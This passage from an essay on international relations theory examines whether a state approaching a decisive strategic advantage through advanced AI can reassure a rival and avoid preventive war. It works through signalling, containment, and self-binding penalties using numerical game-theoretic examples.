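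War can also come late. Suppose instead that the rival's share would stay at 50% for three years and then collapse, and that fighting reduces its payoff by 2. Fighting now is worth 3. Taking half the prize for three years and then fighting the same war is worth about 3.5, so the rival waits until just before the collapse. This may be closer to how a DSA would arrive, since the rival's ability to retaliate could hold up for years and then fail quickly. A long peace early in the competition would not be evidence that the rival had accepted the outcome. But the rival would have to recognise the last safe moment to fight, and it might strike too early for fear of missing it.

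Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro challenge the idea that a fully visible power shift causes war. They point out that military strength usually comes from investments that a government chooses to make. According to a summary of their argument in Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, if a rival can see those investments and they take time to pay off, the threat of preventive war deters the government from making them. War then requires some uncertainty about the build-up, but not about the motives behind it. Iran, for example, says that its nuclear programme is peaceful, but it would say so even if it were building a weapon.

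In the first version of the example, a leading state would have 5 if it kept an even split by not seeking a DSA, and 3 if it sought one and was attacked. It would therefore not seek a DSA if it were certain to be attacked. But it would have about 9.3 if it succeeded without being attacked, so it would take the risk if secrecy led it to think the chance of a strike was less than about 68%.

Advanced AI fits Debs and Monteiro's assumptions poorly. Companies develop it for commercial reasons, and a government might not be willing or able to stop them even if it had no military use for their systems. A rival can photograph data centres from space, but it cannot easily see how capable the systems inside them are. The objection is a good reason to doubt that a slow, open, purely military build-up would end in war, but it is less reassuring about a race in which commercial and military progress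 are hard to tell apart.

### The power-shift problem

Fearon and Powell write about broken bargains, and Patell and Guest apply similar reasoning to signals of restraint. Their power-shift problem is that a signal has to work once the leading state has a decisive strategic advantage, but the information and incentives it provides today may not last that long.

Information about the leading state goes out of date because its behaviour today depends partly on its need for trade and allies and its fear of retaliation. A restrained state keeps its treaties, but an aggressive one may keep them too because it would suffer for breaking them. If both types have equally strong reasons to behave well, the rival learns nothing from good behaviour. Even if the rival learns something, it learns how the leading state acts while other countries can hurt it, but it needs to know how that state would act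 once they no longer can.

Economic growth can weaken a state's incentive to keep a promise. Suppose a government would forfeit $1 trillion if it broke its promise. That is about 3% of annual output in a $30 trillion economy, but it would be about 0.3% if AI made the economy ten times larger. Damage to the country's reputation might also matter less. As Patell and Guest note, states usually hold each other to account through repeated dealings, but a state with a decisive strategic advantage might no longer care much how others deal with it.

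In their model, the penalty m has to matter to the leading state at t2. If V_D is 100 and the penalty loses nine tenths of its weight by then, it would have to be 1,000 today to deter an aggressive state.

Growth could also reduce V_D, a possibility that Patell and Guest do not pursue. A country that has become ten times richer has less use for its neighbours' factories and farmland, and less reason to fear a fine. If the leading state wanted only wealth, the gain and the penalty might shrink together. But if it wanted to be rid of a dangerous competitor for good, greater wealth would not make that goal less attractive. The power-shift problem is therefore worst when the penalty is money and the gain is security or dominance.

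### The type-shift problem

Even a sincerely restrained government may not be the one that ends up with the DSA. Patell and Guest call this the type-shift problem. An election or a coup may bring different people to power, and the people already in power may change their minds. The rival might expect them to change for the worse, on the principle that absolute power corrupts. No official has ever held as much power as a DSA would bring, so the rival has no record for judging how anyone would use it. The current government can do little to bind the next one. Powell lists one Congress's inability to bind another among the reasons a side may be unable to commit to a bargain.

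Let p be the chance that a restrained leading state has become aggressive by t2. Suppose the rival is convinced that the leading state is restrained today, but expects it to exploit its DSA if it changes. Waiting then carries an expected loss of p × V_B, compared with c for a strike, so the rival waits only if

p ≤ c/V_B.

This is the same threshold as for doubts about the current government, 20% in the running example. It may leave little room if the DSA is some years away. If a restrained government has a 5% chance of turning aggressive each year and never turns back, the chance that it has turned is about 19% after four years and 23% after five. (A rival that could see the change happen and still strike in time would not need to count those years. It would worry only about a change that came too late or that it failed to notice.)

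A rival's doubts about the leading state's current government add to its doubts about future ones. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 10% chance that the leading state is already aggressive, and a 15% chance that it will become aggressive later if it isn't now. The rival would tolerate either risk alone, but the combined risk is 10% plus 15% of the remaining 90%, or 23.5%, which is high enough that it strikes.

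Governments can also become more peaceful, which Patell and Guest leave out of their calculation. Suppose the rival believes there is a 30% chance that the leading state's government is aggressive today, which is enough to make the rival strike if nothing could change. If half of aggressive governments would become restrained before the DSA arrived, and only 5% of restrained ones would become aggressive, the chance of facing an aggressive government at t2 would be 15% + 3.5% = 18.5%, and the rival would wait. Whether instability makes war more likely depends on which way the rival expects the leading state to change and how suspicious the rival was to begin with.

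### When a change of type would matter

Patell and Guest present the formula as a way one of their equilibria can break down. Their argument, as stated, is incomplete.

In this pooling equilibrium, both types of state tie their hands by accepting a penalty, m, for exploiting a decisive strategic advantage. The penalty is at least as large as the gain from exploitation, V_D. If the penalty is 120 and the gain is 100, an aggressive state would lose 20 by exploiting its advantage and nothing by abstaining, so it abstains. The rival still doesn't know which type it faces, but it waits because neither type will attack.

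In this equilibrium, a restrained government that turns aggressive still abstains, because the penalty was already large enough to deter aggressive states. The change of type alone therefore does not cause the rival to lose p × V_B by waiting.

The formula applies only if something else changes or the equilibrium is different. The table shows the leading state's payoffs at t2 if its government has become aggressive. As before, r is what an aggressive state loses by leaving its DSA unused and letting the rival catch up.

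| Assumption | Penalty (m) | Gain (V_D) | Cost of an unused DSA (r) | Payoff from exploiting | Payoff from abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the type changes | 120 | 100 | 0 | −20 | 0 |
| The new government wants more | 120 | 150 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| The penalty loses its weight | 12 | 100 | 0 | 88 | 0 |
| The new government fears catch-up | 120 | 100 | 30 | −20 | −30 |

In the second row, power has increased the government's appetite beyond what the penalty was meant to deter. The relevant probability is then the chance that the gain will exceed m, which may be much smaller than the chance that a restrained government becomes aggressive. The rival also has to count governments that were aggressive from the start, since their appetites may grow too. In the third row, the power-shift problem caused the damage.

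The last row fits Patell and Guest's formula best. It belongs to a separating equilibrium, which they show is possible if an aggressive state would rather have an early war than leave its DSA unused (r > c). With a penalty of 120, an aggressive state that tied its hands could get −20 at best, whereas an immediate war would give it −10, so it chooses war and does not send the signal. Only a restrained state signals, so the rival can be certain of its type at t0, as the formula assumes. If that state later turns aggressive, however, it exploits its DSA, because exploitation gives it −20 and restraint −30. This happens whenever the penalty is at least V_D + c but less than V_D + r, or between 110 and 130 in the example. A penalty of 140 would deter even the newly aggressive state, because exploitation would then give it −40.

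The type-shift problem is most serious for signals that work only by revealing what a government wants, since the next government may want something else. A penalty large enough to deter an aggressive state works no matter who is in office, as long as the penalty does not shrink and the gains from aggression do not grow. This is one reason to look for remedies that bind the leading state whatever its motives.

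### Can anyone know future intentions?

Motives still matter, even in the power-shift example. Fearon and Powell have in mind a leading state that will take whatever it can. Suppose instead that it might stay restrained and keep to an even split after it gains its DSA. If the rival gets the whole prize in the first year and war would reduce its payoff by 2, it does better to wait as long as it puts the chance of restraint above about 42%. A large shift in power makes peace depend on what the rival believes about the leading state's future intentions.

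Realists see international politics mainly as a contest for power and security among states with no authority above them, and they doubt that the rival can form such a belief with any confidence. John Mearsheimer, in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), argues that no state can ever be certain of another's intentions, and that peaceful intentions can quickly turn hostile. Dale Copeland, in *The Origins of Major War* (2000), argues that major wars typically begin when a dominant military power expects a steep decline. Its leaders may accept that the rising state is peaceful now and still attack, because they cannot know what it will want once it is stronger. Sebastian Rosato goes further in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014/15), arguing that none of the evidence governments might use, including ideology, arms policy and past behaviour, is reliable, since states with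 peaceful and hostile aims can look alike.

If this argument is right, a leading state gains little from gestures of restraint. The rival could dismiss any of them as something a future conqueror might also do, or as the work of a government that would soon be out of power.

But the rival can wait without certainty if the chance of exploitation is below its threshold, c/V_B. Realists may be right that this chance is never zero, but it does not follow that the rival should assume the worst, as they conclude. No government can be certain of its neighbours' future intentions, so one that fought whenever it was uncertain would be at war with all of them.

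There is also some evidence that leaders distinguish between rising states. In *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992), Randall Schweller noted that, by the strict logic of power politics, a declining dominant state should start a preventive war, but that shifts in power have led to war only some of the time. He found that declining authoritarian leaders had preferred preventive war, while democracies had chosen accommodation, defensive alliances or building up their own strength, depending on the rising state's form of government. He also claimed that no democracy had ever started a preventive war, though he was writing before the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which many people would count as one.

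The pattern suggests that governments do draw conclusions about intentions and act on them. It does not show that their conclusions were correct, and a realist could reply that some of them were simply lucky. The precedents are also an imperfect guide to a DSA. A declining state that misjudged its challenger could usually hope to recover or find allies, so it could act on a rough estimate. A rival facing a DSA might be unable to do either. If exploitation would be fifty times as bad for it as war, war would be the better choice whenever the chance of exploitation was above 2%, and it is hard to see how anyone could be sure that the chance was lower than that under a government that has not yet taken office.

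## The case that a rising state can still reveal its intentions

Not every realist thinks that intentions are unreadable. Some argue that a state's military choices reveal a good deal about what it wants. A state that only wants to be safe needs different things from one that wants to conquer. If this is right, a restrained leading state could bring its rival's estimate of the danger below the threshold for war. (Writers on this subject speak of rising and declining states. The leading state is the rising one here, even if it is already the stronger of the two.)

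### Telling defence from attack

Robert Jervis, whose distinction between signals and indices Spence borrowed, took up the problem in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make its neighbours less safe. The neighbours arm in response, and states that would all have preferred peace can end up as enemies. Jervis argued that the dilemma eases when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. A state that only wants to keep its territory can then buy fortifications instead of bombers. An aggressor cannot conquer anyone with fortifications, so it has to buy bombers, which reveals its intentions.

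Charles Glaser extended the argument in *Realists as Optimists* (1994). An arms build-up can frighten an opponent into becoming more dangerous, so even a purely self-interested state may be safer if it holds back. Glaser thought such a state could show benign intentions by agreeing to arms control, switching to defensive forces or keeping fewer weapons than it could afford.

Yoder (2026) points out in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that these measures have drawbacks for honest states too. A state that cuts its army is more exposed to its other enemies and to the very state it is trying to reassure. If defensive weapons are less efficient than offensive ones, a peaceful state gets less security for its money by buying them. If they are more efficient, a peaceful state loses nothing by buying them, but many aggressive states will buy them too because they are better value, so only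 the most extreme aggressors will stand out.

The leading military technology of an age is often useful for both attack and defence. Powerful AI looks like another example, since Patell and Guest expect it might help a country design weapons for either purpose. So a rival could not learn much about the leading state's plans just from knowing that it was building powerful AI.

### Kydd's two rounds

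Andrew Kydd modeled the idea as a game, most fully in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). Two states can each cooperate or take advantage of the other, and neither is sure what the other prefers. A trustworthy state likes mutual cooperation best, while an untrustworthy one would rather cheat a partner who cooperates. If they play only one round, fear of being cheated can keep even two trustworthy states from cooperating. Kydd therefore gives them two rounds, with less at stake in the first. For example, they might sign a trade treaty, then a security treaty if the first goes well.

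A state that cooperates in the first round risks being cheated by the other side. Restrained and aggressive states both run this risk, but an aggressive state also gives up what it could have gained by cheating first. Suppose the risk is equivalent to a loss of 2 for either type, and an aggressive state also forgoes a gain of 3. By cooperating, a restrained state then loses 2 and an aggressive state loses 5. If the other side's trust in the second round is worth 4 to each of them, only the restrained state will cooperate.

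The first step distinguishes the two types only if it is the right size. If the stakes were half as large, they would lose 1 and 2.5 by cooperating, and both would accept that to gain 4. If the stakes were three times as large, they would lose 6 and 15, and neither would cooperate. Kydd was confident that governments could find a step of the right size. In a passage that Yoder quotes, he wrote that suitable signals will "always be available", so if reassurance fails, the natural conclusion is that at least one side was untrustworthy.

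This is a real improvement on a sacrifice that is equal for both types, which can never show restraint in Patell and Guest's model. In these figures, a state that cooperates falsely gives up two and a half times as much as one that cooperates honestly. That ratio is still far below the more than eleven that their running example requires, because the leading state's power is growing.

### Why a rising state has more reason to pretend

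Kydd's model gives an advantage to whoever moves first, but it doesn't include a state that steadily outgrows the other. Yoder argues that models without such growth make reassurance look easier than it is. An aggressive state fears punishment while it is weak, and showing its aims too early would also provoke opposition that might stop its rise. So it cooperates until it can take more at less risk.

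In the figures above, the aggressive state still loses 5 by falsely cooperating. But if it will be stronger by the second round, the other side's trust may be worth 8 to it instead of 4, and it will pretend. The temptation is far greater if it is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Suppose that one year from now it would gain 100 by exploiting the other side. With the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier, that is worth 90 today, eighteen times what it loses by pretending.

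China's rise shows how hard this makes the rival's task. In the early 2000s China largely went along with the US-led international order. Some American observers noted that a hostile China would have done the same, because cooperation helped it avoid containment and keep growing. Yoder reviewed the evidence on both sides of that debate in *How credible are China's foreign policy signals?* and concluded that optimists and pessimists had each claimed more certainty than China's behaviour could support.

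If the leading state is already the strongest power, its intentions may be somewhat easier to judge. Yoder observes that a declining state has usually shown what it wants at the height of its power, when it faced the fewest constraints. By the same reasoning, a state that has been dominant for decades has had chances to take what it wanted, and the times it held back are some evidence of its intentions. But it held back while nuclear retaliation was possible, and a DSA would remove that constraint.

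Rising power, by contrast, makes a state's threats more credible. In what Yoder calls coercive bargaining, a state tries to extract concessions by looking harder to satisfy than it is. Suppose a rising state vows to fight for an island. If it is bluffing, it risks a war while still weak, over something it might get more easily in ten years. It would do better to back down and wait, so a rising state that makes the threat anyway probably means it.

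| | Coercive bargaining | Reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| What the rising state wants others to believe | It would fight for the prize | It would leave the rival alone |
| What a dishonest rising state does best while it is weak | Backs down and waits | Cooperates and waits |
| Effect of rising power on its signals | Threats become easier to believe | Cooperation becomes harder to believe |

Yoder also finds that a state has reason to be honest about which issues it cares about most when it wants concessions, but has reason to mislead when it wants to seem harmless. In the 1960s, for example, the United States acknowledged that it would give way over Czechoslovakia, which made its promise to stand firm over Berlin more convincing. Nazi Germany, by contrast, misled the Allies in the 1930s by claiming that it wanted only to reunite ethnic Germans. An aggressive leading state could present a military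 AI programme as a search for new medicines, and its rival would struggle to disprove this because the programme might well produce them.

Honest states can also behave in ways that look hostile. In the late nineteenth century, the protectionist United States contributed little to the open trading order that Britain maintained. Britain could not easily tell whether the Americans disliked that order or were happy to benefit from it without contributing. Yoder concludes that reassurance is harder than making a threat believable, not that it is impossible.

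### Opposition that a cooperative state cannot escape

In *Hedging for Better Bets*, Yoder (2019) proposed a remedy that depends more on the rival than on the leading state. In his model, a rising state and a declining state are unsure whether their interests conflict. The rising state can cooperate or not, and the declining state can accommodate it, contain it by measures short of war, or start a preventive war. The remedy is for the declining state to apply some containment even while the rising state is cooperating. An aggressive state then gains less future power from false cooperation, so it has less reason to attempt it.

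In the earlier example, cooperation costs a restrained state 2 and an aggressive one 5, and the rival's trust is worth 4 to the restrained state and 8 to the aggressive one, which is rising. The rival then restricts trade and technology, cutting both benefits by the same share.

| Share removed by containment | What trust is worth to an aggressive state (cost 5) | What trust is worth to a restrained state (cost 2) | Who cooperates |
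|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 4 | Both types |
| 20% | 6.4 | 3.2 | Both types |
| 40% | 4.8 | 2.4 | Only the restrained type |
| 60% | 3.2 | 1.6 | Neither type |

Containment has to remove more than 37.5% of the benefit to make the aggressive state reveal itself, but less than 50% for the restrained state to keep cooperating. Within that range, the rival learns which type it faces. It can then put all its effort into opposing an aggressive state and avoid a needless conflict with a restrained one.

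Yoder appeared to argue the reverse in a 2017 talk at Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy, *Can China's Intentions be Inferred?* He held that a mixture of engagement and deterrence gave China more reason to hide its aims, and that its signals would be most credible when it faced few constraints. The two claims are compatible because deterrence punishes a state only if it misbehaves. If the rival's deterrent threat is to take another 3 from an openly hostile state, that state gains 2 instead of 5 by dropping the pretence, so it has more reason to keep pretending. Containment of the kind in the 2019 model also harms cooperative states, so it reduces the reward for pretending without changing what a state gives up to pretend.

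However, if the rival lifts its restrictions once it sees cooperation, the later prize in the example goes back up to 8, so an aggressive state will cooperate until the restrictions are gone. Unless the restrictions have already done lasting damage to the leading state's growth, the rival has to keep them in place against a state it now believes to be restrained. This harms both sides, and the rival will be under constant pressure to stop. Yoder accepts that power shifts lead to limited competition even between states whose goals are compatible. But he argues that cooperation still reveals enough to dissuade the declining state from preventive war, even when the shift is large. In his model, such wars happen only when the rising state's goals are known to conflict with the declining state's.

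The alternative is to give an aggressive state more to seize now. In his 2013 doctoral thesis, *The Uncertainty of Decline*, Yoder calls this targeted retrenchment. The declining state withdraws from one region and watches what the rising state does there. He applied the idea to American policy in *Why it's so hard for the U.S. to have a coherent China policy* (Good Authority, 2019). If the United States reduced its forces around the South China Sea and China still respected freedom of navigation, that restraint would be better evidence of China's wider aims than restraint under American pressure. Yoder warned that the risks might be prohibitive, since China might use the opening to take control of the sea.

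The thesis tests both devices against four cases, including Britain's withdrawal from the Western Hemisphere around 1900 and American retrenchment from Eastern Europe at the start of the Cold War. The cases largely support the theory, but they suggest that leaders were mostly unaware that their policies could have this informational benefit. This makes the mechanism harder to rely on. An aggressive state may reveal its intentions without anyone planning it, but a rival that does not understand why cooperation under containment is informative may not be reassured by it. In *Political Signaling in an Uncertain World*, an interview with Stanford's Asia-Pacific research center (APARC), Yoder himself said that real actors depart systematically from what rational models predict, and that beliefs are hard to measure.

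A rival also has no obvious reason to want to draw the aggressor out early. *Bad-faith cooperation* (Spaniel and Poznansky, 2020) models a hostile state that can profit by acting against its target but risks provoking countermeasures. The target is best able to avoid early hostility when its countermeasures are of middling cost and effectiveness, because a hostile state has little to fear from weak countermeasures and little to gain by pretending if the target would use very cheap and effective ones anyway. The resulting cooperation may be insincere, but the target benefits while it lasts, and an impatient target can do better than it would if it knew the other state's intentions. A rival facing a DSA has less reason to value such a reprieve, because a few years of good behaviour would not make up for then losing its sovereignty.

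### Rulers who cannot wait

An aggressive state pretends to be restrained because it expects to gain later, so its incentive to pretend depends on how much its leaders value future gains. *A Question of Costliness* (Haynes 2019) models a receiver who is uncertain about both the sender's goals and its time horizon. It opens with Kaiser Wilhelm II, who decided in 1890 that Germany should acquire colonies and build a fleet to challenge Britain's. His government hid these ambitions and stayed on good terms with Britain until 1897, when it began to pursue them openly and set off a naval arms race.

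The timing is puzzling, because Britain was in relative decline and Germany would have been in a better position if it had waited. Haynes attributes the change partly to the rise of the Social Democrats, which meant Wilhelm needed quick successes abroad to satisfy his domestic supporters. Yoder's thesis uses British opposition to Germany in the same decade as one of its cases of limited containment. The two accounts are compatible, because domestic pressure and foreign opposition both reduce what a ruler can expect to gain by waiting. But since both may have been at work, the episode is weak evidence for either mechanism on its own.

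Suppose a DSA worth 100 is five years away, and a leader must forgo a gain of 5 today to keep up a pretence until then. A leader with a discount factor of 0.9 values the DSA at about 59 today and will keep pretending. A leader with a discount factor of 0.5 values it at about 3 and will take the 5. The threshold is a discount factor of about 0.55, so only a very impatient leader would give up the DSA for the smaller gain. For an ordinary prize worth 8 in five years, even the patient leader would stop pretending, since it is worth only about 4.7 to him today.

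Haynes finds that short horizons make signals more credible under some conditions, because states become less willing to accept the immediate losses from misrepresenting their intentions. Haynes also finds that under other conditions short horizons encourage hedging and make it harder for a benign state to show its intentions. In the present example, an impatient restrained state might value the later benefits of trust at less than the 2 it loses by cooperating. It would then stop cooperating and look like an aggressor.

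The rival also cannot see how patient the leading state's government is. After seven quiet years, Britain could have concluded that Germany was satisfied or that it was biding its time. Haynes finds that uncertainty about both patience and goals can make cooperation possible under a wider range of conditions than uncertainty about goals alone. But the two states can cooperate without the rival learning what the leading state will do afterward, which a rival worried about a DSA needs to know.

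### Rising states that choose how far to rise

In most of these models, the rising state cannot affect the shift in power and can only decide how to behave while it happens. In Schram and Yoder's *Putting Yourself Out There* (2025), the rising state's choices partly determine the size of the shift. Only the rising state knows how closely its preferences match the declining state's. In the first round, it chooses how far to revise the existing order at the declining state's expense, and this choice affects how much power it will gain. The declining state can do nothing, fight a full-scale war, or choose "hassling", Schram and Yoder's term for actions between these two that limit the shift.

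Schram and Yoder find that the possibility of hassling, or low-level conflict, prevents war and allows a rising state to communicate its preferences by limiting its revisions or refraining from them. Hassling prevents war in their model because it gives a worried declining state an option besides submitting or fighting, whereas many policymakers regard low-level conflict as a step toward war. They also find, to their surprise, that letting the rising state pursue costly power shifts can leave even the declining state better off. They take these results as evidence against the claim that uncertainty frequently leads states into preventive war against harmless rising powers.

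A limit of this kind avoids the main weakness of Kydd's first step, which is that a small concession today, such as a trade treaty, leaves the later prize intact. A leading state that limits its own rise gives up part of that prize, whatever its motives. If the limit meant that exploitation could never bring the state more than 3, an aggressive government that copied the gesture would also be held to 3. The rival might not learn which type it faced, but it would have much less to fear.

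Fuerst (2010), in *On the Strategic Implications of Power Shifts*, reached a similar conclusion through a different argument. He found that sunk costs have no strategic value for a rising state trying to avert preventive action, but that public promises that would be costly to break and limits on the state's own gain in military power both work well. These measures work by reducing the commitment problem, not by revealing private information.

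Fuerst's main example of success is West Germany between 1949 and 1955. It accepted arrangements with its neighbours, beginning with the European Coal and Steel Community, that encouraged France to allow it a limited rearmament. In his account, Israel attacked Egypt in 1956 largely because Egyptian domestic politics had kept Egypt from offering any such reassurance. West Germany is a favourable case for the theory, though, because it had been defeated and the Western allies still partly occupied it, so it had little freedom to choose a more threatening path.

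Hassling is also risky. In an earlier model by Schram (2020), the rising state does not know how good its opponent is at hassling, so it cannot tell how fast it can grow without provoking a response. Under this uncertainty, being better at hassling can leave the opponent worse off, because it can provoke damaging reactions from the rising state. For instance, a leading state close to a DSA might respond to interference by hiding its progress.

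### Containing a decisive strategic advantage

To make an aggressive state reveal its aims, limited containment must remove much more of the future gain from a DSA than from an ordinary rise. Suppose the aggressive leading state can gain 5 now by dropping its pretence, or wait a year for a DSA worth 90 to it today. It will reveal its aims only if containment cuts the DSA's value below 5, a reduction of more than 94%. The 5 must also be its net gain after the rival reacts. If the rival responds with a war that leaves the leading state worse off by 10, the leading state must be able to seize something worth 15. If it could seize only something worth less than 10, it would keep up its pretence even if containment eliminated the DSA's value entirely.

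The rival could achieve this without ruling out the leading state's DSA by making it less likely. The chance of a DSA would have to fall below 5/90, or 1 in 18. The rival in the running example would strike only if that chance were above 1 in 5, so it would leave even a known aggressor alone. Containment strong enough to reveal the leading state's type would therefore make that information unnecessary for deciding whether to go to war, though it could still help the rival decide whether to trade.

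Delaying the DSA is no easier. If the leader's discount factor were 0.9, the rival would have to postpone the DSA until it was 29 years away. Even at 0.7, the DSA would have to be nine years away.

A rival's trade restrictions could make the leading state poorer without stopping it from gaining a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), but a state with a DSA could force the rival to lift them. The rival might instead protect its nuclear forces so well that exploiting it would still be ruinous for the leading state, but then the leading state would not have a DSA.

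Containment this severe would also stop a restrained state from cooperating, and that is the state the rival wants to identify. If containment removes 95% of the benefits of trust for both types, a restrained state that valued trust at 4 would gain only 0.2 from it, and would not give up 2 to get that. It would keep cooperating only if it had valued the rival's trust at more than 40 before containment. The rival would do better with measures that made exploitation less rewarding without limiting peaceful growth, but a general slowdown in trade or technology would affect both. Retrenchment alone is no better, because the rival would have to leave something worth more than 90 within the leading state's reach.

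The reassurance school has a better case when a DSA is uncertain and some way off, which is how Patell and Guest think it may well look to a rival. Suppose both sides see an even chance of a DSA in five years, and the leading state's ruler has a discount factor of 0.7. An aggressive ruler would then value a future gain of 100 from exploitation at about 8.4 today. If containment reduces the chance of a DSA from 50% to 27.5%, this value falls to about 4.6, and he takes the 5. The restrained state's benefit from trust falls from 4 to 2.2, which still exceeds cooperation's cost of 2. The information matters to a patient rival, because if it knew it faced an aggressor, it would expect to lose 13.75 by waiting and 10 by fighting.

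This depends on the rival acting early. A year before the DSA is due, the same 27.5% chance is worth about 19 to the same ruler, and he will wait. Containment therefore reveals the most about a rising state's intentions while the DSA is still distant, but that is also when a government will find it hardest to justify containing a state that is behaving well.

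## The case for binding the leading state instead of reading its motives

The rival has most trouble reading the leading state's motives when a DSA is close, which is also when a mistake would do it the most harm. It might instead want to change what the leading state could do with a DSA, or what it would gain, so that even an aggressive government would leave the rival alone. The rival could then wait without knowing whether the government it faced was aggressive, much as a bank that holds the deeds to a house can lend without knowing much about the borrower's character. A change of government in the leading state would also matter much less.

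Patell and Guest consider two ways for the leading state to bind itself. It can attach a penalty to exploitation, by tying its hands or incurring a reducible cost. Or it can make exploitation impossible or nearly impossible, which they call a foreclosure guarantee. They trace the idea to Thomas Schelling, who argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a state may need the power to bind itself in order to constrain an opponent.

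### A penalty that works on both types

A large enough penalty, m, for exploitation stops both an aggressive state and a restrained one. The aggressive state gets 100 − m from exploiting and 0 from abstaining, so m has to be at least 100.

With a penalty of that size, the rival can safely wait. A leading state that accepts it ends up with 0, while one that refuses provokes a strike and ends up with −10, so both types accept. Patell and Guest show that this pooling equilibrium exists if and only if m is at least V_D. (The model assumes that a refusal leads to war. This is reasonable, since a restrained state loses nothing by accepting and the rival has cause to suspect one that won't.)

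The main attraction of tying hands is that a restrained state can accept a large penalty because it doesn't expect to incur it. Such a state would accept a sunk cost of no more than 10 to avoid war, but it can accept a penalty of 100, or even 1,000.

A penalty that is slightly too small achieves nothing in the model. If m is 90, an aggressive state accepts the penalty, waits for the DSA, exploits it and keeps 10. In practice the cutoff would be less abrupt, because the rival would not know exactly how much an aggressive state had to gain. Suppose the rival thinks there is an even chance that the leading state is aggressive, and that an aggressive state's gain is equally likely to be anything from 50 to 150. A penalty of 100 then leaves a 25% chance of exploitation, which is above the rival's threshold of 20%. A penalty of 110 lowers the chance to 20%, and the rival waits, even though an aggressive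 state with more than 110 to gain would still break its promise.

The condition for reducible costs is the same. A state that will lose a deposit of 100 if it exploits its DSA has no reason to exploit it. But in Patell and Guest's model, the state also loses the deposit if the rival strikes anyway, so it ends up with −110 instead of −10. If refusing to make the deposit would mean certain war, a restrained state should make it only if the chance of a strike afterwards is below 1 in 11. A sensible contract would return the deposit to a state that is attacked.

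In Quek's experiments on threats, reducible costs were the only kind that made a signal more credible even when low. If governments react the same way to promises of restraint, a leading state might reassure its rival with a deposit far too small to bind an aggressive government.

### When a penalty also reveals the type

In the basic game, no penalty, however large, can separate aggressive states from restrained ones. An aggressive state that has accepted a penalty can always abstain later and get 0, which is better than the −10 it would get from a war. So it accepts any penalty that a restrained state would.

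Patell and Guest's exception is an aggressive state that fears losing r if it leaves its DSA unused and the rival catches up. The table shows what such a state does.

| Penalty (m) | Loss from an unused DSA (r) | Accept, then exploit | Accept, then abstain | Refuse and fight | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 30 | 10 | −30 | −10 | Accepts, then exploits |
| 105 | 30 | −5 | −30 | −10 | Accepts, then exploits |
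| 120 | 30 | −20 | −30 | −10 | Refuses |
| 120 | 5 | −20 | −5 | −10 | Accepts, then abstains |

The types separate only if an aggressive state prefers war to both abstaining and exploiting after accepting the penalty. It prefers war to abstaining if r is at least c, which is 10, and to exploiting if m is at least V_D + c, which is 110. A restrained state doesn't have this fear and accepts the penalty as before, so the rival can tell the two types apart.

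This outcome is no better, because the rival goes to war with every aggressive state when the types separate, whereas nobody fights in the pooling equilibrium. The exception also shows that if r is greater than c, no penalty will make an aggressive state accept and then abstain. The state will exploit its DSA if the penalty is below 110 and choose war if it is above 110. A foreclosure guarantee would not help either, because such a state would rather fight than live under one.

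The leading state's fear of being overtaken therefore matters as much as the size of the penalty. If the rival accepted limits on its own AI programme, r might fall from 30 to 5, and an aggressive state would then accept a penalty of 120 and keep its promise. Patell and Guest write about a commitment that the United States makes alone, but they suggest that stronger measures may be available to several countries acting together, and the effect of the rival's limits on r is one reason to think so.

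### Why audience costs are too small

The most familiar way for a government to bind itself is a public promise. The American government could declare that it will use powerful AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty, and rely on voters and foreign governments to punish it for breaking its word. Patell and Guest doubt that such punishment could come close to matching the value of a decisive strategic advantage.

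Voters might not want to punish their leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the country seemed to have gained by it. If the chance of punishment were only one in five, voters would have to impose a loss of 500 to deter the government as effectively as a certain loss of 100, and removing it from office may be the worst they can do. Because of the power-shift problem, foreign governments might no longer be able to punish the leading state. Even in ordinary crises, the evidence for audience costs is thin. Quek cites Marc Trachtenberg's study of a dozen confrontations between great powers, which found little sign that audience costs had been crucial in any of them.

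Patell and Guest think there would be some audience costs. A government that had spent heavily on demonstrating restraint might face more anger at home if it then broke its promise, because voters would resent the waste as well. But they conclude that these costs are probably too small on their own to make a promise credible.

### Giving up part of the advantage

The leading state could instead surrender some of its capability. Suppose that it gives up a share s of its advantage, and that exploitation would then do the rival only 1 − s times as much harm. A rival that waits loses (1 − s)V_B if the leading state is aggressive, so it holds off when

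(1 − π)(1 − s)V_B ≤ c.

If there is an even chance that the leading state is restrained, the left side is 0.5 × 50 × (1 − s), or 25(1 − s). This is at most 10 when s is at least 0.6, so the leading state has to give up at least 60% of its advantage.

| Chance that the leading state is restrained (π) | Rival's expected loss if it waits and the leading state gives up nothing | Share the leading state must give up |
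|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | None |
| 70% | 15 | 33% |
| 50% | 25 | 60% |
| 25% | 37.5 | 73% |
| 0% | 50 | 80% |

Even a state that everyone knows to be aggressive can avoid a war in this example by giving up 80% of its advantage. This protects the rival without revealing anything about the state's motives. An aggressive state that keeps 40% of its advantage can still gain 40, assuming its gain shrinks in proportion. That is much better for it than a war, so it would make the same offer as a restrained state.

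Surrendering capability also makes penalties more practical. If it reduces an aggressive state's gain from exploitation from 100 to 40, a penalty of 40 is enough to deter that state. Patell and Guest expect any single measure to be inadequate but think several together might reassure a rival. The arithmetic supports their view, as long as the measures don't all fail for the same reason.

A real advantage would not divide so neatly. To disarm a nuclear power, the leading state might need to find its submarines and shoot down any missiles that survived. Giving up either ability might protect the rival almost completely. But scrapping 60% of its new weapons might make no difference if the remaining 40% could do the job. If the leading state gives up enough, it no longer has a DSA. Patell and Guest observe that this is partly a matter of definition. A state that has powerful AI but verifiably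 doesn't turn it into weapons could be described either as having a DSA and showing restraint or as not having one.

### Escrow

The leading state could place money, property or computing power in escrow with an independent third party, and forfeit it if it attacked its rival. Patell and Guest consider this one of three speculative mechanisms, along with active shields and automatic degradation. They think the United States is very unlikely to accept any of them today, and they find it far from obvious that it should.

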